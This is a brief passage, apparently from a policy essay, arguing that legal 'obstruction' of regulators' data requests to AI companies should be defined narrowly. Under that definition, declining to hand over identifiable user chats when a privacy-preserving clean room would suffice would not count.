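They would also have to define obstruction narrowly. It should include ignoring an approved data request, but not refusing to hand over identifiable chats when a clean room would be enough. Otherwise the companies that best protected their users' privacy would face the lowest threshold.
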